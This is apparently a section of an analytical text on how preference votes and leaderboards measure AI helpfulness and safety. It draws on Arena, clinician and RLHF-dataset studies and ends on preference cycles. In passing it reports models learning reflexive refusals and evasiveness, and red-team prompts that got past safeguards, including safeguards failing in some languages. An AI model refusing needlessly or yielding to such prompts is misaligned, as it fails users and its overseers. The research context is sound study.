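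Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source models but also refused more often. Lower-quality open-source models can therefore compete by answering risky prompts that proprietary models refuse. If every developer had to follow the same moderation policy, open-source models would lose this advantage, and Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that the market could become more concentrated in favor of proprietary models. This estimate is a model-based prediction about a policy nobody has tried.

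A leaderboard win on a risky prompt may therefore reflect a model's willingness to answer more than the quality of its answer. The hazardous share of prompts, p in the previous section, can also vary. If users write fewer risky prompts when they expect a refusal, the models' policies help determine how many votes safety can affect.

Voters may also penalize milder forms of caution. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) fitted a more detailed choice model to 241,768 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025 and used an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Voters strongly disliked tentative answers and answers with a negative tone, such as telling the user that something is a terrible idea. Sometimes a user needs to be told this, for instance one who plans to take ibuprofen with warfarin.

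Tone is only loosely related to safety, however. "Do not take these together" is both firm and safe, while a tentative answer may be a poor one from a model that doesn't know. Caoui also found that voters valued answers from models that scored high on knowledge tests, whatever the prompt was about, so voters prefer competence as well as disliking hedging.

### Clinicians as voters

Unlike the Arena studies, the study by Elhassan and colleagues includes a judgment of how harmful each answer was. It used MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians compare answers to medical prompts without knowing which models wrote them. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models. The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties.

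On the clinicians' scale from −2 to +2, −1 means the answer has notable problems, such as leaving out a key constraint, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count both as failures. The twelve models they list had the following harmlessness results, in order of preference.

| Model | Bradley–Terry score | Harmlessness failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% |
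| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, also had the highest failure rate. Its preference lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash was small, implying a 52% win rate, but its answers failed two and a half times as often. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-lowest failure rate but ranked second to last in preference. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

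The paper argues that preferred models have more harmlessness failures, but its summary statistics don't all support this. Its chart of preference against harmlessness failures gives a rank correlation of −0.64, and the meaning of the minus sign depends on which way the preference axis runs. If a higher value means more preferred, preferred models fail less, which is the opposite of the paper's argument. If a higher value means a worse rank, preferred models fail more.

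The twelve models in the table fit neither reading. The rank correlation between a model's place in the preference order and its failure rate is about 0.06, which is close to zero. Without GPT-OSS 120B it rises to 0.38, which would mean that preferred models tend to be safer. There is no sign in the table that preference tracks harmlessness across models, but twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

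Elhassan and colleagues also write that some of the most preferred models had negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. But in their table, every average for harmlessness is positive, and the only negative average for accuracy belongs to Qwen-VL Max, which is ninth in preference.

### Different models, different cases

The larger problem is that the models did not answer the same questions, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Specialists chose models that suited their work, and only five of the twelve models have results for heart tracings, which had by far the highest failure rate. A model that receives harder cases will have a higher failure rate even if it is as safe as the others.

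Neither of the top two models has results for heart tracings, so those can't explain the gap between 18.0% and 7.2%, but other differences in their cases might. The harmlessness failure rate was 31.2% in pathology and 1.4% in reproductive health. If two models were equally safe within each specialty, but one got about 36 percentage points more of its cases from pathology and correspondingly fewer from reproductive health, that alone would make their overall failure rates differ by nearly 11 points.

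Harmlessness failures also rose from 22.0% on short case descriptions to 36.9% on long ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, in which no model fails more than 18.0% of the time. A thirteenth model that the table omits could explain the discrepancy only if it failed very often and supplied a large share of the answers.

So the ranking of models by failure rate is unreliable. The finding that danger is concentrated in certain kinds of case is much more reliable, because the difference between pathology and reproductive health is large and the figures for both are based on more than a thousand answers.

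### When the vote and the safety rating disagree

Comparing two answers to the same case avoids the problem of unequal cases. Elhassan and colleagues calculated two rates for the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, about a fifth of the total. The contradiction rate is the share of votes for the answer that the clinician rated worse on a given quality. The non-informativeness rate also includes votes for an answer rated the same as the other.

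| Quality | Chosen answer rated worse | Rated equal | Rated better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |

The non-informativeness rate for harmlessness is 46.0%, the sum of the first two columns, and most of it comes from equal ratings. If both answers warn clearly about bleeding and both get +2 for harmlessness, the clinician has to choose on other grounds, perhaps which answer explains the alternatives better. That vote counts as non-informative, but it doesn't indicate a problem.

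Clinicians voted for the answer they rated more accurate about 97% of the time when the accuracy ratings differed, and for the one they rated less harmful 93% of the time when the harmlessness ratings differed. Independent raters' scores might match the votes less often, but these figures don't support the idea that clinicians routinely vote for answers they believe are more harmful.

In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer was no better than the rejected one on harmlessness, accuracy or any other safety-related quality the clinician had rated.

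### Do surface features outweigh safety?

To predict the votes from different groups of features, Elhassan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each group. Their measure of fit was McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of a coin toss)

A coin toss gives each vote a probability of 0.5. An R² therefore means that the regression typically gave a probability of 0.5^(1 − R²) to the vote the clinician cast.

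| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusing or referring the patient onward | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

From the first two rows, Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does, 75% against 73%. The two groups share most of their predictive power, about 0.4 of R². Adding the other features to the safety ratings raises R² by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the other features raises it by at most 0.143.

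The label "surface" is doubtful as well. Length is a surface feature, but clinicians judged clarity and completeness, which can affect safety in medicine. An answer about ibuprofen that never mentions blood thinners is dangerous because it is incomplete. The study's own scale gives −1 to answers that omit key constraints.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from a second group of clinicians, 357 users of a site where they ask their own questions and compare two answers. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But when Wu and colleagues adjusted for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, length no longer predicted the votes, and the models' scores barely changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the unadjusted scores). A few models did change rank, including the leader, which fell to third.

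Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of the votes. About a third of the reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Some clinicians had caught an invented finding or a nonexistent reference. The reasons come from a small, self-selected group, and a clinician who prefers detail may still miss a dangerous detail. Still, they are consistent with clinicians rewarding more substance than the word "surface" implies.

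The R² for refusals is much lower than Pasch's results would suggest. Refusals made up only about 1.5% of answers in the analysis by case length, so they could not have explained much. But a penalty as heavy as the one on Chatbot Arena would still have given an R² of roughly 0.004, about twenty times the reported value. Clinicians may be more tolerant of refusals than Chatbot Arena voters are, or these refusals may have been more sensible. The researchers also detected refusals with simple text rules, which could have weakened the measured effect.

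### How careful votes can favor a less safe model

Clinicians side with the safer answer 93% of the time, yet they rank the model with the most failures first. Differences between the models' cases may partly explain this, but the same thing can happen when the cases are identical.

If two models had the failure rates of the top two, 18.0% and 7.2%, and failed independently on the same cases, only the first model's answer would be harmful in 16.7% of comparisons, and only the second's in 5.9%. In the other 77.4%, both answers would be acceptable or both would be harmful. If clinicians chose the safe answer 93% of the time when only one was harmful, the first model would lose most of those comparisons. It could still reach an overall win rate of 52% by winning 59% of the rest.

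Elhassan and colleagues' central warning is therefore correct, although several of their statistics don't hold up. A model that ranks first in preference votes doesn't necessarily have a low rate of harmful answers, even when the voters are experts who usually recognize harm and vote against it. Their remedy, discussed in a later section, is a ranking in which safety ratings override votes. It requires asking clinicians about safety separately from preference.

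## Asking about safety and helpfulness separately

Analysts can build a separate scale for safety by asking raters which answer is safer, as well as which is more helpful. Consumer researchers were already asking several questions about each pair of products in the 1960s and had a statistical model for the replies.

### Two scales and a correlation

*Multivariate Paired Comparisons* (Davidson and Bradley, 1969) extends the Bradley–Terry model to raters who judge each pair of items on several qualities. Each item gets one score per quality, and each pair of qualities gets a number for how strongly the votes on them are correlated.

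With two qualities, the model reduces to a short formula. Let x be the probability that a rater finds A more helpful than B, and y the probability that a rater finds A safer. Each comes from its own Bradley–Terry scale. Then

P(A wins both) = xy + ρ√( x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two votes. If ρ is zero, the votes are independent and A wins both with probability xy. If ρ is positive, the answer that wins on one quality tends to win on the other as well.

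In an earlier example, 73% of raters found A more helpful and 27% found it safer. The table shows how often each combination of helpfulness and safety votes would occur at three correlations between them.

| Outcome | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wins both | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| A more helpful, B safer | 59% | 53% | 47% |
| B more helpful, A safer | 13% | 7% | 1% |
| B wins both | 14% | 20% | 26% |

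A's two win rates are 73% and 27% in every column, so the correlation changes neither ranking. But it does change how often a person has to give up one quality to get the other, from 72% of comparisons in the first column to about half in the last. Two separate leaderboards would not show this difference, because it appears only when raters answer both questions about the same pair of answers.

Bradley illustrates the model with a small test in which tasters compared three brands of chocolate pudding on taste, color and texture. In 45 of the 62 comparisons, the taster preferred the same brand on all three qualities. If the brands had been evenly matched and the votes independent, this would have happened about 16 times. The test found no significant difference between the brands on any quality, but a taster who preferred one pudding's taste usually preferred its color and texture too, and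 the correlations between qualities were between 0.59 and 0.68.

Some of that may be personal taste. Another likely cause is the *halo effect*, in which liking something overall raises a person's opinion of its separate qualities. If this also happens with chatbot answers, votes on safety will partly repeat the votes on helpfulness.

Analysts also have to decide whether the scores should account for the correlations. In *Modelling Dependency in Multivariate Paired Comparisons*, Dittrich, Francis and colleagues asked 266 students in Vienna which of two Austrian party leaders was more competent on social issues, and which on economic issues. When they treated the replies as independent, the Green leader came first on both, although the lead on economic issues was not statistically significant. When they allowed for dependence between replies, the conservative leader moved clearly ahead on economic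 issues.

Separate scales can still be appropriate despite this reversal. The scores in the second model describe how a student would choose given all of that student's other replies. Readers of a safety leaderboard want to know how often raters find one model safer than another, which a separate Bradley–Terry fit estimates directly. Dependence among a rater's votes still affects the margins of error, because a hundred votes from one rater usually carry less information than one vote each from a hundred raters.

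### Separate prompts for each quality

AI developers adopted separate questions early. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gave paid online workers two tasks. In one task, workers asked a model for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, which developers call *red-teaming*, and chose the more harmful one. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harm. Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2 in 2023, training one model to predict votes on helpfulness and another to predict votes on safety.

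Testing safety and helpfulness on separate prompts keeps results on ordinary requests from outweighing results on hazardous ones. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons to score 24 versions of Anthropic's models. If 3% of Arena's prompts are hazardous, Arena would need about 270,000 votes in total to get 8,135 on hazardous prompts.

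The researchers plotted harmlessness against helpfulness, with an Elo score on each axis. Models that Anthropic had trained on human votes showed a trade-off between the two. Models that learned harmlessness from an AI judge with a written list of principles were less harmful at the same level of helpfulness. A single ranking could not have shown this. But the chart was too imprecise to separate models with similar scores. Each version averaged about 680 harmlessness comparisons, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points in its win rate, or 26 Elo points.

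When workers judge safety and helpfulness on separate prompts, nobody votes on both qualities for the same pair of answers, so the correlation in Davidson and Bradley's model cannot be estimated. The two scores also describe different situations. A worker who tries to trick a model into planning a bank robbery learns little about what it would tell a patient who asks in good faith about ibuprofen.

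The difference in prompts also affects how to interpret the best-known finding from these data. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained *preference models*, which predict which answer a rater will choose, on one kind of vote and found that they did significantly worse than chance on the other. On red-team prompts, the models trained only on helpfulness votes tended to favor the answers that workers had marked as more harmful.

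So helpfulness votes are a misleading measure of safety when a user is trying to cause harm. The harm votes came only from red-teaming, so the finding doesn't show that helpfulness and safety conflict on everyday requests. Preference models trained on both kinds of vote predicted both well, and the largest models were the least sensitive to the proportion of each kind in the training data. They may have learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt and score each by its own standard.

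More recently, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used separate sets of prompts to measure how much helpfulness models lose and how much safety they gain from safety training. They compared four open models with copies from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. To measure helpfulness, they used 1,800 prompts in six languages that sound sensitive but are harmless, like the question about killing a frozen process. A helpful answer to these prompts is also a safe one, so a comparison can measure helpfulness alone. GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more useful. To measure safety, they used prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and measured how much less often the safety-trained version gave unsafe answers.

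Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. The model Qwen3-32B seemed to be an exception because it lost little helpfulness in some of these languages. The safety measurements showed that this was because its safeguards often failed to engage in those languages. Someone who saw only the helpfulness votes would have mistaken this safety failure for a success.

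Yoon and colleagues also found that refusals accounted for most of the lost helpfulness on the hardest set of prompts, but for much less on the other two sets. When both versions answered, the safety-trained one tended to give less usable detail. The comparisons revealed this difference, which a count of refusals would have missed. However, an AI judge made the comparisons, and the previous section showed that AI judges and people can treat cautious answers very differently.

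### Two votes on the same answers

In *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University had more than 70 workers judge answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, to red-team prompts. Workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which gave both judgments on the same pairs.

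The instructions defined helpfulness without regard to harm. For a question about making methamphetamine, a detailed and accurate recipe counted as both helpful and extremely harmful. This separates the two questions in principle, but on hazardous prompts the helpfulness score partly measures how much a model assists with wrongdoing.

A related project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), compared separate questions about safety and helpfulness with a single question that combined them. The table shows how often two raters agreed. The last column converts agreement into accuracy, assuming that every case has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it with the same probability a. Two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)².

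| Question | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Safe RLHF*: which is more helpful? | 69.0% | 81% |
| *Safe RLHF*: which is safer? | 66.5% | 79% |
| *Safe RLHF*: both qualities combined | 61.7% | 74% |
| *BeaverTails*: which is more helpful? | 62.4% | 75% |
| *BeaverTails*: which is more harmless? | 60.9% | 73% |
| *BeaverTails*: is this answer safe? | 81.7% | 90% |

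In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed more often on each separate question than on the combined one. Quality inspectors also approved at least 90% of the separate labels they checked but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. One would expect both results if a combined question leaves each rater to choose how much weight to give safety.

The evidence for asking separately is weaker when *BeaverTails* is considered. Its raters answered separate questions and agreed about as often as the *Safe RLHF* raters did on the combined question. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the projects used different raters and had them judge different answers, but separate questions evidently don't guarantee agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers only about 63% of the time in a sample of roughly 320 comparisons.

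Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether a question works, because raters could all agree that the longer answer is safer and all be wrong. A better test is whether the separate votes contain information that the combined vote lacks. Ji and colleagues trained one model on separate rankings and another on combined rankings, then had GPT-4 compare each with the original Alpaca-7B. The model trained on separate rankings won 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, while the other won 65% and 69%. The two models were also trained with different methods, so the separate rankings may explain only part of the difference.

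A successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), contains separate votes on helpfulness and safety, along with a single overall preference, for each pair of answers. Models that learned from the separate votes were again both safer and more helpful than models that learned from the overall preferences. An analyst could also apply the method described earlier to these three votes to estimate how much weight raters give to helpfulness.

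### Refusals and the meaning of "safer"

Asking raters to judge safety alone doesn't tell them what counts as safer. Suppose someone asks how to pick a neighbor's lock. One model replies "I can't answer that", and the other explains why it won't help and suggests calling a locksmith if the user is locked out. Neither response helps the user break in, so a rater who must choose the safer one has to invent a reason.

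Bai, Jones and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models on the votes. A flat refusal scored very well on red-team prompts, and models found refusing much easier to learn than being helpful. Some early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Because workers had always picked the *more harmful* answer, the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. In early trials that asked for the less harmful answer instead, workers who were trying to provoke harm sometimes found the instruction confusing and made mistakes.

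For the *Constitutional AI* tests, Anthropic told raters to prefer the less evasive answer when two answers were equally harmless. This small change can greatly affect a safety ranking. Suppose one model refuses every red-team prompt, while another gives a harmless explanation 90% of the time and a harmful answer 10% of the time. The refusing model is safer, but its win rate on the safety question depends on how raters judge the 90% of pairs in which both answers are harmless.

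| Instruction when both answers are harmless | Win rate of the model that always refuses |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the refusal | 100% |
| Call a tie | 55% |
| Choose the less evasive answer | 10% |

With the last instruction, the more dangerous model wins nine comparisons in ten, which puts it about 380 Elo points ahead on a scale that is supposed to measure safety.

Anthropic's results changed in the direction expected from this example. The harmlessness gap between its purely helpful model and its helpful-and-harmless model was much smaller than in the earlier paper. The helpful-and-harmless model's harmlessness score fell late in training, which the researchers attribute to its growing evasiveness. But the same model was becoming less harmful according to a separate measure, which estimated the harmfulness of each answer on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic had also switched to a different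 company's workers, so the instruction may not explain the whole change in the gap.

The rule against evasiveness made sense for Anthropic, which wanted to build an assistant that explains its objections. Allowing ties is better for a ranking, because a tie leaves the refusing model slightly ahead on safety, as it should be, and its unhelpfulness appears on the helpfulness scale.

An answer can be harmless without being a refusal, and separate labels let researchers check how often this happens. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) used an automated classifier on the conversations that *BeaverTails* workers had labeled harmless and found 19% of them unhelpful. If the classifier is roughly right, most of the harmless answers still gave the user some help.

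Raters can also apply different definitions of harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) reexamined answers from PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter policy, and some labels flipped. Most of the changes involved borderline answers that stated facts neutrally but could still have helped someone do harm. The original workers had judged whether an answer neutralized the risk in the question, while the stricter policy was based on whether the answer could enable harm. More raters would not have resolved this disagreement, because it came from the definitions. A safety ranking therefore needs a published definition of harm.

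### When both answers are harmful

A comparison has a winner even if both answers are dangerous, as they often are when weak models answer red-team prompts. Workers labeled 55% of the *BeaverTails* answers unsafe. If the two answers in a pair were unrelated, both would be unsafe about 31% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

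It is hard to choose the less harmful of two unsafe answers when, for example, one vaguely encourages a violent crime and the other gives precise instructions for a minor fraud. *BeaverTails* had a rule that safe answers always rank above unsafe ones, which should have produced plenty of agreement. Raters still agreed on only 61% of harmlessness rankings, so they probably often disagreed when both answers were unsafe or both were safe.

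A Bradley–Terry scale has no natural zero, and more comparisons can't supply one. Ji and colleagues used the safe-or-unsafe labels to set it. They trained a model to give each answer a harm score, with the comparisons determining the gaps between scores and the labels pushing unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. On answers held back for testing, the score fell on the correct side of zero 96% of the time, but it predicted which of two answers raters would rank as more harmful only 74% of the time.

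Raters were also more consistent when judging whether one answer was safe than when choosing the safer of two. This contradicts the usual argument for comparisons, that people find them easier than scoring answers one at a time. The two agreement rates aren't strictly comparable, because a yes-or-no label requires less judgment than a score out of ten and many pairs are close. Still, an operator who can ask only one question per answer has good reason to use the yes-or-no label for safety.

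Harmlessness rankings add information that harm labels lack. When Ji and colleagues replaced the rankings with automated classifiers for the 14 harm categories, the resulting models won at most 65% of harmlessness comparisons against Alpaca-7B, as judged by GPT-4, down from 83%. A ranking can show which of two harmful responses is worse, such as a rude remark and a bomb recipe, even when both would get the same label. As a compromise between labels and rankings, *PKU-SafeRLHF* grades harm as minor, moderate or severe.

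### Whether raters can keep the qualities apart

Suppose a rater's vote on safety depends partly on how helpful the answer seems. If the halo adds 0.3 of the helpfulness gap to the safety gap, then

log-odds that A wins the safety vote = (s_A − s_B) + 0.3(h_A − h_B)

Suppose model A leads another model by 1 on helpfulness but trails it by 0.2 on safety. If the helpfulness lead adds 0.3 to the log-odds that a rater calls A safer, the total is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so 52% of raters call the less safe model safer. This error is most likely to reverse a safety ranking when the models are close in safety, and it benefits helpful models most.

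With separate questions, the analyst can rank the models on helpfulness, provided that safety doesn't influence the helpfulness votes. But the votes alone aren't enough to determine how strongly helpfulness influences the safety votes (the halo), just as overall votes aren't enough to determine the weight on safety.

*BeaverTails* offers some indirect evidence on whether workers judged the two qualities separately. Scores from a model that predicted the workers' helpfulness rankings had no significant correlation with the safe-or-unsafe labels. If workers had given their favorite answer a good mark for everything, the correlation should have been strongly positive. But helpful answers to red-team prompts are often harmful, which pushes the correlation toward negative. A moderate tendency to mark the favorite answer well on both qualities could have canceled this out.

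An operator could measure the halo more directly with pairs of answers that are equally safe, such as two wedding speeches. Raters who separate safety from helpfulness should call a tie on safety or split evenly. If they call the better speech safer 60% of the time, the halo is about 0.4 in log-odds on those pairs. The halo might differ on medical questions, so the operator would also want medical pairs that experts have judged equally safe.

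Another test assigns the two questions to different people, so one rater's general liking for an answer cannot influence the other's vote. If votes on helpfulness and safety correlate at 0.5 when one person casts both, but at 0.1 when two people do, most of the correlation comes from the raters rather than the answers. In the pudding test, where the brands hardly differed, splitting the questions between tasters would probably have removed nearly all of the correlation.

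Using different raters for each question also protects the ranking by preventing a rater's answer to one question from influencing their answer to the other. Anthropic's separate tasks had some of this protection, but the clinicians' study had none because the same person gave both judgments. The protection is incomplete, since a fluent answer can still sway the safety judgments of people who never see the helpfulness question.

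The order of the questions matters for similar reasons. *BeaverTails* workers always judged safety first and saw the safety labels while they ranked helpfulness, so an "unsafe" label could have lowered an answer's helpfulness rank. Asking half the raters about safety first and the other half about helpfulness first would expose this effect but not remove it, since the first question might still influence answers to the second in both groups. Votes on whichever question came first are the least affected, so an operator could fit the scales to those alone but would lose half the data.

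Many studies put each answer on the left half the time, but Bradley notes that this balance doesn't exactly cancel a bias toward one side. Suppose model A would win 73% of comparisons without this bias, a gap of 1 in log-odds, and being on the left adds 0.5. A then wins 82% of comparisons on the left and 62% on the right, for an average of 72%. The error is small here but grows with the bias. Raters who find safety hard to judge may rely more on position for that question, so safety and helpfulness each need their own estimate of the bias.

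None of these designs helps a rater who doesn't know that an answer is dangerous. Bai, Jones and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking them.

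## Cycles and other failures of a single score

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model one score, whether raters vote on overall quality or on safety alone. Those scores always produce a ranking, even if no ranking is consistent with the votes. If most raters prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, the majority preferences form a *cycle*, and any ranking of the three models contradicts at least one majority. Preferences without cycles are *transitive*.

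### How several qualities produce a cycle

Suppose three models have these scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on safety and style, C beats B on helpfulness and style, and A beats C on helpfulness and safety. A voter who picks the model that wins on more qualities therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is a cycle. This voter counts wins and ignores their size. If the voter added up the scores instead, every model would total 6, and the voter would be indifferent.

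The same table produces a cycle even though each voter is consistent. Suppose one voter cares only about helpfulness and ranks the models A, C, B. A second cares only about safety and ranks them B, A, C, and a third cares only about style and ranks them C, B, A. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. This is Condorcet's paradox. A Bradley–Terry fit to these votes gives all three models the same score and predicts that each pair will split evenly, but each pair splits two to one.

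May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported preferences with this structure among 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners two at a time. The first partner was the most intelligent but the plainest, the second was the best looking but poor, and the third was the richest but the least intelligent. The students preferred the first to the second by 39 votes to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. Seventeen students had this cycle in their own choices, about twice as many as would be expected if they had all chosen by tossing coins.

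May concluded that in many situations with several criteria, no single scale of value can represent people's preferences even approximately. The experiment only weakly supports this broad claim. One of the three majorities was only four votes, and each student judged each pair once, so a single careless choice could create or hide a cycle.

### Cycles in one person's choices

Two qualities are enough to produce a cycle if a rater ignores small differences in one of them. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants, or the more experienced one if their intelligence test scores are too close for the difference to be trusted. A rater could likewise choose the safer answer if its safety score is more than one point higher, and the more helpful answer otherwise.

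| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

A beats B and B beats C on helpfulness because the models in each pair are only one point apart on safety. But C is two points safer than A, so C beats A on safety.

Tversky tested whether people choose like this, using gambles that each offered a prize from $4.00 to $5.00, with a smaller chance of winning the larger prizes. The card for each gamble gave the prize as a number but showed the chance as a slice of a disc, which made small differences in the odds hard to see. Eight students, picked from 18 in a preliminary session, chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

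Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices, and five of those cycles were statistically significant. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when two gambles were next to each other in the series. But when the choice was between the first and last gambles, that student chose the larger prize only 15% of the time.

In a second experiment, 15 students chose between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. About 31% of the triples of applicants formed a cycle, compared with the 20% that Tversky expected from transitive preferences plus random error. None of the students had noticed the cycles in their choices, and a few firmly denied making any.

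Tversky had selected both the people and the options to produce cycles, and did not claim that cycles are common. When 36 other students chose between gambles with three different spacings, 13 fitted the cyclic pattern with the original spacing, compared with only six and eight with the other two. But Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, still found systematic violations in an experiment designed to exclude several suspected artefacts of research on gambles, so the effect isn't only a product of Tversky's methods.

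Tversky also proved which ways of weighing qualities avoid cycles. Suppose a voter compares two answers one quality at a time, converts each gap into an advantage for one answer, and adds up the advantages. With three or more qualities, the voter is sure to avoid cycles only if every advantage is proportional to its gap, as in a weighted sum. With two qualities, the advantages can also grow faster or slower than the gaps, as long as they do so in the same way for both qualities once the units are adjusted.

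For example, a voter who squares each gap gives large gaps extra weight. With two qualities, this doesn't change the result, because the larger gap wins with or without squaring. With the three qualities in the first table, the voter's preferences form a cycle in the opposite direction to the earlier one. A now loses to C because its two-point deficit on style counts for 4, while its one-point leads on helpfulness and safety count for 1 each.

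The psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied to this line of research in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argued that a person can have a transitive ranking at every moment and still produce cyclic averages, because the ranking changes from one moment to the next. This explanation has a testable limit. Any ranking of A, B and C can agree with at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". If a person's choices come from changing rankings, then

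P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Regenwetter and colleagues found that most data of this kind are consistent with changing but transitive preferences. Even the choices of Tversky's student with the 15% figure are close to consistent. For the worst triples of gambles, the student's three proportions sum to 2.15, which exceeds the limit by less than one standard error.

Who is right makes little difference for a leaderboard. The three single-minded voters in the first example reach the limit of 2 exactly, and pooled votes from many such people would look like the votes of one person with a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly suggests that AI models whose own choices seem inconsistent may be combining several coherent orderings.

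### Why one trade-off weight prevents cycles

If voters disagree only about how much to weigh helpfulness against safety, and vote without error, majority preferences can't form a cycle. In the weighted sum used earlier, a voter's overall gap between A and B is w times the helpfulness gap plus (1 − w) times the safety gap. As w rises from 0 to 1, the overall gap moves in a straight line from the safety gap to the helpfulness gap, so it crosses zero at most once and the preference between A and B switches at most once. If A is more helpful and B is safer, voters with w above some threshold vote for A and those below it vote for B. If A is better on both qualities, everyone votes for A.

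If an odd number of voters are ordered by weight and none is indifferent between any two models, the majority agrees with the median voter on every pair. When the median voter prefers A to B, everyone on at least one side of that voter does too, because the single switching point can lie on only one side. Together with the median voter, they form a majority. The median voter ranks models by a weighted sum, which can't produce a cycle, so the majority has no cycle either.

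A Bradley–Terry ranking can still be wrong about these voters. Suppose three of five voters have w = 0.8 and the other two have w = 0.2.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Value at w = 0.8 | Value at w = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The median voter has w = 0.8 and ranks the models A, B, C. Majority votes give the same ranking, since A beats both B and C by three votes to two each, and B beats C by five to none. But B wins seven of its ten votes and A only six, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first and predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, when A actually beats B 60% of the time. Without C, A would be first. The next section discusses rankings that change when a model is added.

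The majority order is also no guide to safety. In this example the majority's favorite, A, is the least safe of the three models.

### What brings cycles back

The proof fails if voters use thresholds, as in the employer example, or if they care about a third quality. With three qualities, a cycle can appear even if every voter cares about all of them. In the first table, this happens if each of the three voters puts a weight of 0.4 on a favorite quality and 0.3 on each of the others. But that cycle is fragile, because the three models are equally good on average. Raising A by 0.2 on every quality would put it first and end the cycle.

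*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that a majority vote over three attributes, with some randomness in each, can produce cycles of any length and strength. It can also match any set of win rates among three options.

Prompts can produce a cycle even if voters agree completely and care about only one criterion. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate the mathematics with four unusual dice. Here, each die can stand for a model, and each face for the quality of its answer to a random prompt.

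| Model | Quality of its answers |
| --- | --- |
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

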